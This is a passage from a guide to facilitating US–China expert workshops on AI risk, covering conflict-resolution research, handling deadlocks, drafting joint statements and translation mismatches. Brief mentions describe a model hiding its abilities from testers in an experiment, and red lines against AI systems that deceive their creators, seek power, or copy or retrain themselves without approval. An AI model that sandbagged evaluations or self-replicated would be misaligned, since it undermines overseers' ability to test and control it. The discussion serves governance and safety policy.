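The evidence from the participants is mixed. *The Impact of a Workshop upon Grass-Roots Leaders in Belfast* (Doob and Foltz, 1974) reports interviews with 40 of the 56 participants nine months after the workshop. Many felt that it had helped them personally. It also helped some to develop or carry out plans at home despite intimidation, but Doob and Foltz concede that the results were "not clear-cut". Du Pisani adds that most of the 40 had found the workshop very stressful, and that most thought the stress had helped them learn. The interviewers had run the workshop, and the 16 people they did not interview may include those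 who suffered most. The interviews make it unlikely that most participants regretted going, but they can't rule out serious harm to a minority.

The critics had a stronger case about the goals. Most of the people interviewed had expected a conventional conference on Northern Ireland. The organizers had given them a written announcement, but it listed learning what happens in groups first and working on goals connected with Belfast second. Most participants did not understand what they were agreeing to. The methods' long record elsewhere doesn't resolve this complaint, because people who sign up for group training in the United States have a fair idea of what to expect.

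Doob later accepted part of the criticism. In 1985 he told du Pisani that the intervention at Stirling had been "highly inappropriate" in retrospect, and that he now considered sensitivity training potentially destructive. Rouhana cites the workshop when he warns that contact can backfire if it does not suit the stage a conflict has reached. Du Pisani also writes that one participant was killed for having taken part, but he gives no source, so this can't be treated as an established fact.

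An organizer of AI workshops is unlikely to put anyone in that sort of danger, but could much more easily repeat the mistake about consent. Engineers who prepared to discuss incident reports and then spend the first morning on a trust exercise have a similar but less serious complaint.

### The facilitator's ordinary moves

Most useful facilitation is less ambitious than anything at Stirling. Guest and colleagues recommend several simple moves that suit a technical workshop:

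- Ask open questions. "What would have to happen before your laboratory delayed a release?" is better than "Would you delay a release for safety?", which has only one respectable answer.
- Restate a view, and keep correcting the restatement until the person who holds it accepts it.
- Point out where people are talking past each other. One expert may be judging the models people use today while another is judging models that nobody has built yet.
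- Supply a fact that some of the participants are missing.

Restating an expert's position accurately takes longer than it might seem. Suppose an expert defends the early release of weights, and the facilitator says, "You think openness matters more than safety." He objects that openness improves safety, because more people can look for faults. She tries again, saying, "You think a released model is safer because outsiders will test it." He agrees, but adds that this holds only where outsiders have enough computing power to run the tests. She includes this condition in her third version, which satisfies him. It also lets his opponents investigate how many outside laboratories have that much computing power.

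Ten two-minute restatements take 20 minutes of a 90-minute session, so the facilitator should save them for views that somebody is about to attack. She can also ask the attacker to do the restating, because experts who first have to describe an argument to its owner's satisfaction will usually respond to a better version of it.

Guest and colleagues also advise pointing out areas of agreement before exploring disagreements. This makes people more comfortable, but a facilitator can overdo it. If the group spends the first hour on shared worries about AI, a skeptic has to spoil the mood to disagree. A better starting point would be a fact or fear that the skeptic accepted in her interview.

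Participants may also stop analysing when the audience changes. In 1969, Doob held a workshop on East African border disputes at Fermeda, an Italian ski resort, where people worked in small groups of mixed nationality. Du Pisani reports that many returned to their nationalistic positions when the groups came together and they faced their own compatriots. A facilitator who hears a candid explanation in a small group should therefore ask the speaker for permission to mention it in the full session, and should not expect the speaker to repeat it there unprompted.

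### When supplying a fact becomes advocacy

Burton let the outside social scientists at his workshops contribute information about the origins and development of conflict in general, but not about the particular dispute. When the participants began to look for solutions, the scientists could also suggest forms of cooperation. Guest and colleagues would let facilitators go further and supply technical findings, including research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. At a workshop on the dangers of AI, those findings are often the subject of the dispute.

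A facilitator can still safely supply facts that anyone can check, such as when a law took effect or how many models a published test covered, because it doesn't matter who raises them.

Other true statements are harder to use fairly. Suppose a model hid its abilities from testers in an experiment designed to encourage this. Alarmed experts would see the result as a preview of future systems, while relaxed ones would attribute it to the contrived test. A facilitator who describes both the result and the setup is reporting a fact. If she also calls the result a warning, she sides with the alarmed experts. Leaving out the setup has much the same effect, and participants are less likely to notice.

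Even complete and accurate descriptions can mislead people when the facilitator chooses which studies to describe. Suppose ten studies have looked for this behavior and four have found it. A facilitator who worries about AI mentions three of the four during the day, each time in answer to a genuine question. If she had picked three of the ten studies at random, the chance that all three had found the behavior would be

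(4/10) × (3/9) × (2/8) = 1/30,

or about 3 percent. Participants who assume that she is choosing fairly will conclude that the behavior turns up in far more than four studies out of ten, although she has told them nothing false.

If an expert claims that no study has ever found such behavior and the facilitator says nothing, her silence helps him. She can invite another expert to comment, but that works only if someone else in the room knows the research.

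Supplying facts becomes advocacy when the facilitator's own opinion, rather than the group's question, determines which facts she supplies. The best test is whether she would have mentioned a study if it had come out the other way, but only she can apply it, and people are bad at judging themselves on this. Others can look for outward signs, such as a tendency to offer facts just after someone she disagrees with has spoken, or to explain the weaknesses of studies on only one side. Guest and colleagues' advice to keep the discussion on risks makes this bias more likely.

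The most practical safeguard is to have two experts with opposite views present the evidence. Three weeks before the workshop, the organizers ask them to write two pages together. On the first page they set out what they both accept, and on the second what they dispute, with the best study on each side. At the workshop each speaks for ten minutes, starting with the finding most awkward for their own view. The facilitator asks questions but adds no evidence.

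The two experts need to disagree about the risk, whatever their nationalities. If one is American and the other Chinese, a second pair with the nationalities reversed can present the next topic, so that neither view looks like a national position.

Giving two speakers equal time can also make lopsided evidence look balanced. If nine studies out of ten support the same conclusion, the joint paper should include that count. An expert who rejects the count should explain which studies he would leave out and why.

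The group will also need facts that nobody foresaw. Participants can write their questions on a board, and the two experts can answer them after the next break, giving a source that others can check overnight. The facilitator's colleague can tally the facts that the facilitator supplies herself. If nine of the twelve she has supplied by lunch on the first day help the same side, the reason may be innocent, such as more errors by the other side. Her colleague should tell her anyway, and she should leave the afternoon's facts to the two experts.

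## Intervening when the discussion is stuck

A discussion is stuck when people keep repeating themselves and nobody learns anything, but an angry discussion isn't necessarily stuck. *Interpersonal Peacemaking* (Walton, 1968), a study of quarrels between managers, argued that people need time to set out their differences, and some sign that the other side has understood them, before they can look for common ground. *Toward Innovative Solutions*, Kaufman's guide to running workshops for groups in conflict, likewise tells facilitators to discourage solutions until the points of firm disagreement are clear. A facilitator who interrupts a heated argument too early may therefore stop people from saying what the group needs to hear. A rough test of whether a discussion is stuck is whether anyone has said something new in the last 15 minutes.

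### Finding the cause

When a discussion stalls, the facilitator has to work out why, because a remedy for one cause can be useless for another. For example, more evidence won't get an engineer to talk about a subject her ministry has told her not to discuss.

| Cause | Usual sign | A question that tests for it |
|---|---|---|
| Different meanings | Each side finds the other's answers baffling, or both accept a sentence and draw opposite conclusions from it. | "Can you give an example of what you would count?" |
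| A disputed fact | People cite different studies, figures or memories. | "If their figure turned out to be right, would you change your mind?" |
| Incompatible values | People accept the same facts and still want different things. | "If we knew the answer for certain, would you still disagree?" |
| A limit set by a government | Someone gives the same answer in nearly the same words, whatever the argument, and avoids even invented cases. | In private: "Is this something you are able to discuss?" |
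| An event outside the room | A whole delegation becomes colder overnight, on every subject. | In private: "Has something happened since yesterday?" |

Limits set by governments are the hardest to recognize, because people under instructions usually defend the position as their own. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government than American participants do, and think these ties may restrict what they can say. But security clearances, government contracts and cautious employers can restrict Americans too. When experts keep repeating a position, a facilitator shouldn't assume that the Chinese ones are under orders and the American ones are just stubborn.

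Bad feeling can add to any of these causes. Walton separated substantive issues, such as policies and resources, from emotional ones, such as distrust and resentment. He thought that people could settle substantive issues by bargaining or problem-solving, but had to work through emotional ones by changing how they saw each other. For example, the director of a Chinese laboratory may dispute a sound statistic because an American called the laboratory reckless the day before.

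### Walton's three cases

Walton, who taught at Harvard Business School, acted as the third party in about twelve disputes over a year and a half. He wrote up three in detail.

In one case, Walton facilitated a discussion between Fred, who ran production at a division of a medical supply firm, and Charles, who ran personnel. They were arguing about whether managers could make a scheduling decision before Charles had taken legal advice. The decision could easily have waited, because the schedule was three weeks off and Charles needed only a couple of days. Walton let them argue until they began repeating themselves, then asked whether they were really disagreeing about when production had to consult personnel. The discussion that followed confirmed that they were, so settling the schedule would not have resolved that dispute.

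The two men also remembered an earlier meeting differently. Walton asked what each would do about the discrepancy. Fred said he would drop it, while Charles said he would find a witness and cross-examine him. The answers helped Charles see that his habit of cross-examining people was not always productive, though they couldn't establish what had happened at the meeting.

Later, an argument about the price of milk in the canteen turned into personal attacks. Walton ended it by summarizing each man's main point, so neither got the last word. He then brought in the chief engineer, the only colleague on good terms with both, who told them they were lecturing each other. They worked until 11:30 that night. Both said they were satisfied, although Charles still showed some distrust the next day. He left the company, mainly over his relations with his boss, before anyone could tell whether the improvement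 would last.

Another case shows how a third party can make matters worse. Sy, the assistant director of a manufacturing division, resented Mack, its controller. Walton arranged for them to meet over drinks but did not make sure that Mack knew why, although everyone else at the table did. Mack avoided the subject, and at a staff meeting the next morning Sy pounded the table in front of him. Mack then complained that the evening had been "rigged" and told Walton, "I'll never trust you again." About six weeks later, Walton checked separately that each man wanted to talk, then took both to a long lunch with nobody else present. They reconciled, and Walton saw them working well together when he visited two months later.

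In the remaining case, two program directors in a government agency, Bill and Lloyd, disagreed about the role of Lloyd's staff in a joint project. Walton restated Lloyd's complaints alongside Bill's answers. Lloyd then raised a more personal concern, that nobody recognized his experience. He later concluded that Bill understood him, because Bill could describe his position accurately to a larger meeting.

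These cases are better evidence of how an intervention works than of how often it works. Walton chose them partly because he had a free week after each one to write it up. He said he was developing a theory, not testing it, and that someone in his position was a less reliable judge of his own effects. He couldn't reconstruct much of the worst quarrel between Mack and Sy because he had been too absorbed in it to remember what he did. All six men had also attended sensitivity training, which Walton thought made them more responsive to his interventions, although most were not inclined to stay that open on their own once they were back at work. Each pair also had a common employer, unlike experts from rival states.

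### From the lightest intervention to the heaviest

A facilitator should normally start with the lightest intervention that fits the cause of the impasse, because participants can ignore a misjudged remark more easily than a misjudged adjournment.

| Intervention | Most useful for | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the pattern | A cause that is still unclear | It takes ten seconds, and people often correct themselves. | It sounds like a reprimand if it singles anyone out. |
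| Restate both positions | Different meanings | It exposes disagreements that don't exist. | A careless version starts a new argument. |
| Narrow the question | Different meanings, disputed facts | The group gets something it can finish. | It may remove the part one side cares about most. |
| Ask what evidence would change each view | Disputed facts | It separates facts from values and instructions. | Nobody likes to answer "nothing would" in public. |
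| Take a break | Anger, fatigue, bad news | People can change their minds without an audience. | Delegations may spend it agreeing to stand firm. |
| Talk privately with each side's senior member | Government limits, outside events | Some limits never come out any other way. | Junior members may suspect a deal. |
| Form a small mixed group | Disputed facts, different meanings | Four people can think aloud more easily than sixteen. | The others may reject what it produces. |
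| Write down the disagreement | Values, government limits | The group can move on without anyone giving in. | It may fix positions that were starting to soften. |
| Adjourn | Outside events, missing evidence | It prevents further damage. | The group may never meet again. |

The facilitator doesn't have to try all these interventions in order. If a delegation has instructions to leave, she should go straight to its senior member.

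In a more demanding version of restating, each side argues the other's case. Kaufman uses this role reversal after a first round of debate and finds that people usually present the most extreme form of their opponents' position. This may be useful, since the opponents can then say what they actually believe. The exercise is risky in an AI workshop, though, because a Chinese engineer may not want colleagues to hear him make Washington's case for export controls, even as a game.

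The argument for a break rests on Walton's view that people think best under moderate tension. If there is too little, they have no reason to reconsider anything, and if there is too much, they become rigid and see fewer alternatives. He took this from experimental work on how individuals process information under stress, and his own cases only illustrate it. When a debate turns into shouting, Kaufman tells everyone to "freeze", often while they are still pointing at each other, and asks them to assess what they are doing. Scientists may find that theatrical, and a coffee break is a reasonable substitute.

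Differences in rank can spoil private talks and small groups. Walton cites a 1955 experiment by Thibaut and Riecken in which people persuaded someone of either higher or lower status to cooperate. They warmed less to the lower-status person afterwards, and Walton's explanation is that they saw that person's cooperation as obedience. In a workshop, a laboratory director might likewise dismiss a junior engineer's real change of mind as obedience, so a small mixed group should contain people of similar standing.

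Guest and colleagues recommend working groups for a deadlocked meeting because a few people may find a position that everyone can share. Kaufman describes a more structured procedure, in which each side spends 20 minutes in its own room listing at least five concessions it could accept and at least five minimum demands. Two mixed teams then spend another 20 minutes trying to reconcile the lists. If that fails, the organizers can introduce comparable cases from elsewhere. For participants from the conflicts over Abkhazia, South Ossetia and Nagorno-Karabakh, they used places with substantial autonomy, such as Finland's Åland Islands. The participants agreed on a statement of principles, and on more of it than the organizers had expected, although the states conceded more than the separatist regions did. The method can therefore produce agreement among participants, but war later broke out in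 all three regions, in 2008 and 2020.

### When the cause lies outside the room

After Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended military talks as well as talks on law enforcement and climate change, according to Kimmel. He also recalls major pullbacks after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese jet in 2001. The climate talks stopped because of the Taiwan visit, not a disagreement about climate, so a facilitator could not have kept them going by helping the negotiators discuss climate.

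Unofficial meetings are less exposed to this, since no government has to announce that it is suspending them, but participants may still find it unsafe to attend. The organizers can agree at the start who will call whom after a crisis and how long a postponement may last before they set a new date. If news of a crisis arrives during a workshop, the facilitator should acknowledge it and let each delegation make a short statement without replies. She should then ask the senior members privately whether their colleagues can stay, because pressing people to continue may get them into trouble at home.

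Governments can also bring their limits and grievances to talks. The first official US–China talks on AI, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024, were about AI risk and safety, according to the US National Security Council's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The South China Morning Post (2024) reported that, before the talks, American officials said they would raise China's use of AI and ruled out negotiating over US technology protection policies. Afterwards, according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*, Washington said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing said it had taken "a stern stance" on American restrictions.

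Kimmel writes that past efforts at official talks on AI safety turned into "energetic airings of grievances". The two governments' statements after the Geneva talks only partly fit that description. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), from a Chinese state broadcaster, called the exchange professional and constructive. Geopolitechs, a website on technology and geopolitics, saw very limited consensus and no material outcome. But China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) noted that the lack of decisions or a joint statement was expected, and that both governments expressed satisfaction. Governments write such statements partly for domestic audiences, so a complaint may take up a larger share of the text than it did of the meeting.

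The two delegations chaired the Geneva meeting jointly, whereas a workshop has a facilitator who can give each side ten minutes for its grievance, write it down and return to the agenda, although this won't resolve the grievance. RSIS (2024), an analysis from a Singapore school of international studies, argues that talks on AI cannot be completely separated from the wider relationship and predicts that export controls will remain contentious. Kimmel advises leaving the controls to the economic channels where governments already discuss them. This is sensible for diplomats, but experts may have to discuss the controls as one cause of missed tests.

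### Leaving a disagreement standing

A facilitator should stop trying to resolve a disagreement when each side can explain the other's reasons accurately and nothing the group could learn during the workshop would change either view. Disagreements about values often reach this point. So do disagreements that depend on a government's instructions, sometimes within minutes.

Walton accepted that his methods had limits. He was more cautious in disputes between unions and employers, because a real conflict of interest would eventually go to bargaining and a dispute about rights would go to a legal process. He also thought that if Fred and Charles had differed more fundamentally about their jobs, the firm would have had to change its structure or its staff. Experts face a similar limit with export controls, because they can analyze the controls but have no power to lift them.

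If the facilitator keeps pushing for agreement, the group may adopt a sentence vague enough for everybody to read in their own way. But she may also decide too early that an argument can't be resolved, especially if she has strong opinions and the people she agrees with are starting to lose. Her colleague should have to agree before she closes the subject.

To make a record that both sides accept, each side can write two sentences on what it thinks and why. The other side reads them and asks about anything unclear, but only the people who hold a view may change the description of it. The whole group then adds what it agrees on and what would justify reopening the question. It helps to label views by their content instead of by nationality, because an American may hold what everyone has been calling the Chinese view. A good check is whether each side would read the whole record aloud to its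 colleagues at home as a fair account.

### A deadlock over export controls

In a hypothetical case, six American and six Chinese experts are writing a joint paper on loss of control of AI systems. A Chinese engineer wants the section on missed safety tests to mention American controls on chip exports. Most of the Americans refuse. After 40 minutes, both groups are repeating themselves, and the facilitator has to decide what to do.

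When the argument over mentioning the controls repeats itself, the facilitator says, "We have heard the same reasons twice. What would the mention do for the paper?" Saying "Let's not get distracted by politics" would have sounded neutral but given the Americans what they wanted, a paper that left the controls out.

**She restates both positions** until each group accepts her account of its view. The Chinese experts think it misleading to discuss missed tests without mentioning a cause that some of them deal with every week. The Americans think readers in Washington will take any mention of it as a call to lift the controls. Part of the deadlock arises because the Chinese experts are talking about an explanation and the Americans about a recommendation. But the Americans still object to the explanation, so she would lose both groups' trust if she announced that they really agreed.

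The facilitator narrows the question to whether a shortage of computing power leads laboratories to test less. She doesn't propose a euphemism such as "resource constraints", which would be quicker, because the group would then argue over wording before it knew what it wanted to say.

**She asks what evidence would change each view.** An American says he would want to know whether a laboratory with fewer chips had any choice about how much testing it did, so the group works through an example. A laboratory has 100 units of computing power a month and uses 90 for training and 10 for tests. Export controls reduce its supply to 80. If the laboratory cuts both activities in proportion, 8 units remain for tests. If it protects training and cuts that only to 75, 5 remain. In the second case, testing falls by 5 units. The shortage alone would explain 2 of these, and the laboratory's priorities would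 explain the other 3. Both groups accept the arithmetic. The facilitator could spoil the exercise by asking which real laboratory the example resembles, because that would invite someone to disclose figures that the ground rules protect.

The senior American still rejects any reference to the controls, in the same words as before. Since his answer has stayed the same as the arguments changed, the facilitator suspects that there is a limit on what he will accept.

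**The facilitator calls a 20-minute break, tells everyone that she will speak to each side's senior member, and spends ten minutes with each.** The American explains that his institute advises a government agency and forbids staff to sign comments on current export policy. His Chinese counterpart fears that a paper that reports missed tests without giving a cause will make Chinese laboratories look careless. She asks each of them what she may repeat. Carrying offers between them would be a serious mistake, because it would make her a mediator without anyone's agreement, and the other ten experts would return to find their paper half negotiated.

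**She proposes a small mixed group** of two Americans and two Chinese, all of similar rank, with 45 minutes to describe how a shortage of computing power affects testing in any country. She includes an American who thinks the controls do reduce testing and a Chinese engineer who thinks laboratories could test more if they wanted to. The four most agreeable people would have produced a text sooner, but the other participants would probably have rejected it. The four write that a laboratory short of computing power may test less, that its own priorities affect how much less, and that the paper does not assess why any laboratory has a shortage.

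Some of the Chinese experts object that the Americans have got what they originally wanted. They have a point, because leaving the controls out favors the people who never wanted them included. If the facilitator called the text a fair compromise, she would be taking a side.

**She suggests a written record of the disagreement.** It can't go into the joint paper, since it would have to name the controls, so the group keeps it as a separate, unsigned note:

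> Those who want the paper to name export controls think the controls are one reason laboratories lack computing power. Opponents think readers would take this as policy advice, which some participants are not allowed to give. Everyone accepts that a shortage of computing power can reduce testing. The group will return to the question if a laboratory publishes figures on its testing from before and after the controls.

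The group also agrees that anyone may publish a separate commentary under their own name on the same day as the paper.

**The facilitator postpones the decision to publish for two weeks** so that people can consult their employers. She doesn't announce that the group has reached agreement, because an employer who read that in the news might order someone to withdraw. The senior American's institute approves the text. One Chinese expert removes his name because the paper leaves out the controls. The other eleven publish it, and he publishes his commentary the same morning.

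## Who drafts the joint statement

In the invented dispute over export controls, four experts wrote the compromise after the whole group had heard the arguments. Organizers who write the joint statement have more influence over it, and participants may not notice how much. Before anyone drafts a statement, the organizers have to decide whether the meeting should produce a public text.

### Whether to publish anything

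Publishing nothing is best for candor, as Samm Sacks pointed out in the NPR story that KPBS republished. But people who didn't attend then learn nothing unless a participant tells them.

The organizers can instead write a neutral summary that sets out the arguments without naming anyone or saying who was right. Participants will speak almost as candidly if they can first check it for details that identify them. But a minister who reads that "some experts" favor a measure can't tell whether that means two people or twenty.

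In a chair's statement, the chair draws conclusions on his or her own authority. An official example is Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), from a Shanghai meeting that several heads of government attended. Organizers of expert meetings can do something similar. In April 2026, more than 100 experts met at Asilomar in California to discuss AI in the nuclear and biological fields. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, published seven principles that the conference secretariat had adopted based on those discussions. No participant had to sign, so the secretariat could be blunt, for instance in calling AI companies "geopolitical actors", but readers can't tell how many of the experts would agree.

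Two organizations can also issue a statement in their own names. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association did this after a Track II dialogue on biosecurity in Beijing in November 2025. In NTI's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026), the two organizations agree that nobody should ever create "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. An engineer who attended was not asked to sign, so she did not need her employer's permission.

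Participants give up the most candor, and gain the most influence, when they sign a joint text. In FAR.AI's announcement of the Venice meeting, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the four scientists who convene IDAIS, said that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a reference for their policies, but he gave no example. Signers have to defend every sentence at home, as the members of Kelman's writing group knew, so they become cautious as soon as drafting starts. The resulting text can be vague. Futurism found that the Venice statement proposed many remedies but was "relatively vague" about the risks and how they might come about.

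An organizers' summary is usually enough for a first meeting. A signed text makes more sense when group members have met several times and know what the others can support.

### Why the first draft matters

Whoever writes the first draft largely decides what the group will argue about. Participants correct the sentences in front of them and are less likely to notice what is missing. If a draft on AI incidents leaves out open models, the final statement probably will too, although nobody decided to exclude them.

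The order of topics also matters. People are freshest when they discuss the opening paragraphs, and journalists later quote them. A drafter who opens with loss of control and puts the benefits of AI on the last page implies that loss of control is more important without having to argue for it.

The drafter's wording has a further advantage when every change needs everyone's consent. Suppose each of 16 experts is 95 percent likely to accept an amendment, and they decide independently. The chance that all of them accept is 0.95^16, or about 44 percent. The original sentence will therefore stay more often than not, even though almost everyone would have accepted the alternative. An expert who dislikes the sentence can refuse to sign the statement, but few will do that over one sentence.

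A shortage of time also helps the drafter. If 30 people spend four hours on a text, each can speak for eight minutes on average. The English version of the latest IDAIS statement is about 1,500 words long.

### Four ways to write it

The convener's staff can write a coherent text faster than anyone else. Drafting also gives them all the advantages just described, which is a serious problem if they have strong views on the subject.

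A drafting committee with members from both countries prevents either country from controlling the text. It is slower, and its members may trade one side's favorite paragraph for the other's without asking whether either is right. If all the members agree about AI risk, the skeptics in the larger group still have no representative on it.

Another option is for a different participant, called a rapporteur, to write up each session, so that no one person controls the record of the whole meeting. But someone still has to combine the write-ups, and that editor has most of the power a single drafter would have.

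In the single-text procedure, a third party keeps the only draft and revises it after hearing criticism from everyone. The negotiation scholars Roger Fisher and William Ury popularized it in their handbook *Getting to Yes* (1981). (Roger Fisher is not the Ronald Fisher who developed third-party consultation.) Their main example is the Camp David talks of 1978, where American mediators took one text through 23 drafts in 13 days before Egypt and Israel accepted it. In a workshop, the procedure has five steps:

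1. The facilitator asks participants what they need the text to do and what they could not sign. She does not ask them for drafts.
2. She writes a rough version and tells everyone that it is nobody's proposal and that she is not asking them to accept it.
3. Participants tell her what is wrong with it and why. They don't rewrite it, because people who have written a sentence tend to defend it.
4. She revises the text and shows everyone the new version with the changes marked. The group then criticizes it again, as often as necessary.
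5. When she can no longer answer one objection without causing a worse one, she asks each person to accept or reject the whole text.

The main advantage is that participants can criticize the text without committing themselves to anything. A Chinese engineer can explain why a sentence would hurt her company without making a counteroffer that she would have to justify at home.

The facilitator still chooses which criticisms to act on. She also takes on part of a mediator's job when she proposes wording, so the group has to agree to this beforehand. Someone who has campaigned for a particular answer should not control the draft alone, but she could share the work with a colleague who disagrees with her. With that safeguard, and a record of every change that all participants can read, the single-text procedure is the best of the four for producing a statement that people will sign.

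### The five IDAIS statements

The table gives the main demands of each statement, and the number of signatories on the lists that IDAIS published for the first four.

| Meeting | Main demands | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | Register powerful models. Shut down every copy of a system that crosses a red line. Spend a third of AI research budgets on safety. | 19, including Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Max Tegmark |
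| Beijing, 2024 | Prohibit systems that copy or improve themselves, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. | 24, including Geoffrey Hinton, Fu Ying and executives of Zhipu and ByteDance |
| Venice, 2024 | Prepare for emergencies. Require developers to show that a powerful model is safe before they deploy it. Fund research on safety and verification. | 31, including former Irish president Mary Robinson and an Anthropic researcher |
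| Shanghai, 2025 | Test and monitor advanced models. Agree on red lines that countries can verify. Develop systems that are safe by design. | 32, including Dan Hendrycks, a co-founder of the Chinese company Stepfun and two staff of a state-affiliated think tank |
| London, 2026 | Protect infrastructure from AI-enabled cyberattacks. Test dangerous models and delay their release if necessary. Make screening of synthetic DNA orders mandatory. | The four conveners and others |

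The statements have become more urgent. The Oxford signatories wrote of a risk "in the coming decades". Concordia AI points out that the Shanghai statement was the first to describe some of the danger as already present. The London signatories expected people with very few resources to acquire some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They were mainly concerned with what criminals and terrorists might do with AI, and mentioned loss of control only as a later risk. This focus brought IDAIS closer to the topics the former negotiators in Kimmel's poll thought most promising.

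No signatory on the first four lists gives OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek as an employer. ByteDance's head of research signed only in Beijing. People from these companies may have refused to sign or never had the chance. The lists are also not entirely reliable. The organizers have published two for Venice, one that includes Ya-Qin Zhang and the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song and one that omits them both.

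Very little is public about who wrote the statements. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* says only that the first day's discussion in Beijing "culminated in" a statement. FAR.AI's announcement about Venice says that participants spent the first half of the event developing the text before policy experts joined them. Tsinghua University reports that the scientists in London "drafted and signed" theirs over three days. It also reports that Fynn Heide, head of the Safe AI Forum, had taken a delegation to see Yao a month earlier, but not whether they discussed a draft. None of these accounts names a drafter, and all are consistent with the organizers preparing a text in advance and participants amending it.

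Participants' own accounts include little about the drafting. Bengio said the red lines were "a core focus of the discussion" in Beijing, according to a news report carried by Today in the Markets. It isn't clear from this who proposed the five lines or whether the group rejected a sixth.

The Venice statement is the most revealing case because two versions of it are public. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for the research funds to grow to "a significant fraction" of worldwide spending on AI research and development. Noema says it prints the recommendations in full, but its version sets the target at a third. Before developers deploy a powerful model, the IDAIS version requires a quantitative analysis that would convince scientists that the design is safe, while Noema's requires a transparent demonstration that the probability of harm is low.

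Neither publisher says which wording came first. If Noema's did, somebody softened the demand for a third of the money, a demand the Oxford signatories had already made of companies. Either way, somebody changed important wording, and readers can't tell whether the signatories asked for the change or even knew about it.

### The Singapore Consensus

A larger and more varied group produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities in 2025. Singapore's government convened the meeting in April. According to Euronews (2025), it drew representatives of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and leaders from 11 countries, including the United States and China. The contributors, who included staff of Singapore's media development authority, took part in their individual capacities.

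The Singapore document is also milder than the IDAIS statements. It lists research proposals on assessing AI systems, making them trustworthy and controlling them. A company scientist can support more research on testing without asking her government to ban anything, so the wider participation does not show that the participants in Singapore resolved disagreements that those at IDAIS could not.

Singapore also had an aim of its own. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the outcome of a second meeting in May 2026, says that the government organized the meeting to encourage investment in AI safety research. A small state friendly with both Washington and Beijing may be more neutral between them than an American nonprofit, but it can still want a particular kind of document.

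### English and Chinese versions

Two language versions have parity when neither takes precedence over the other. Treaty drafters often make this explicit by declaring both texts equally authentic. An expert statement needs parity because participants will show it to colleagues who read only one of the languages.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI published the Oxford statement in English and Chinese, but the two versions differ in meaning. In the English version, the signatories believe that AI "may pose" an existential risk, while the Chinese version uses *jiang*, which means "will". A skeptical scientist who agreed with the English sentence could therefore sign the statement and unknowingly endorse a prediction in Chinese.

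The English also calls AI safety a "global public good", an economist's term for something that benefits everyone and that markets tend to underfund. In Chinese it became a "common interest" (*gongtong liyi*), which is a weaker argument for public money. The translators had settled on the standard economic term by the time of the Venice meeting, as Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) shows. (AIR is the university's Institute for AI Industry Research, which Zhang founded.)

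The English and Chinese versions of the London statement differ in more places, although Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) labels the English text the original and the Chinese text an official translation.

| Passage | English | Chinese, translated back |
|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | Trillions of dollars and millions of lives | Hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives |
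| Non-state actors | Individuals and non-governmental groups with the intent and capacity to misuse AI | Groups or individuals acting without a government's authorization |
| Ability to evaluate models | "Domestic" capacity | *Zizhu* capacity, a word that also suggests self-reliance |

The numbers look like a slip between the two counting systems. The difference in definitions could matter more. Private hackers hired by a government are non-state actors under the English definition but not the Chinese one. An American and a Chinese official, each reading the version in their own language, could both support joint action against non-state actors but disagree about whether it covers those hackers.

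Tsinghua AIR does not say who approved the translation. A better arrangement is for each side to name one bilingual expert who did not draft the text. The two experts compare the versions sentence by sentence, especially numbers, definitions and words such as "may" and "should", and both sign a note saying that the versions match. If they can't agree on a sentence, the note gives both meanings. Participants sign the statement only after the experts have finished, because a later correction would change what they had signed.

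### One sentence in three drafts

According to the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), red lines can govern harmful uses of AI by people or harmful behavior by AI systems acting on their own. DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024) quotes one of the Beijing rules on AI behavior, that no system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". In a hypothetical workshop, a facilitator begins the single-text procedure with a similar sentence.

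> **First draft:** No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval.

Most of the Chinese experts work for companies that publish their models' weights. They object to "able to" because a capable model with access to its own files might be able to copy them, so the sentence could outlaw their products even if no model ever copied itself. Some of the Americans think "human approval" is too weak because a developer could approve everything in advance with one click. An American skeptic doesn't want to condemn ordinary work, since engineers already use models to write code for training new ones.

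> **Second draft:** No developer should let an AI system copy itself to outside computers, or change its own training, unless a named person has approved that action.

The Chinese experts gained a rule about what developers allow, so publishing weights does not break it. The Americans gained a requirement that someone who can be held responsible approve each action. The skeptic can accept the rule because engineers may still use models in training if somebody approves.

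The Americans who worry most about loss of control now object that the rule comes too late, because a company can't stop a model that can copy itself after releasing it. They want tests before release. The Chinese experts would accept tests, but not foreign inspectors.

> **Third draft:** No developer should let an AI system copy itself to outside computers, or change its own training, unless a named person has approved that action. Before releasing a model, developers should test whether it could do either without approval, and report the result to their own national authority.

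The worried Americans have gained a test that covers open models but lost a prohibition on dangerous abilities. The Chinese experts have kept foreign inspectors out and avoided a ban on open release, but Chinese companies have a new duty to report.

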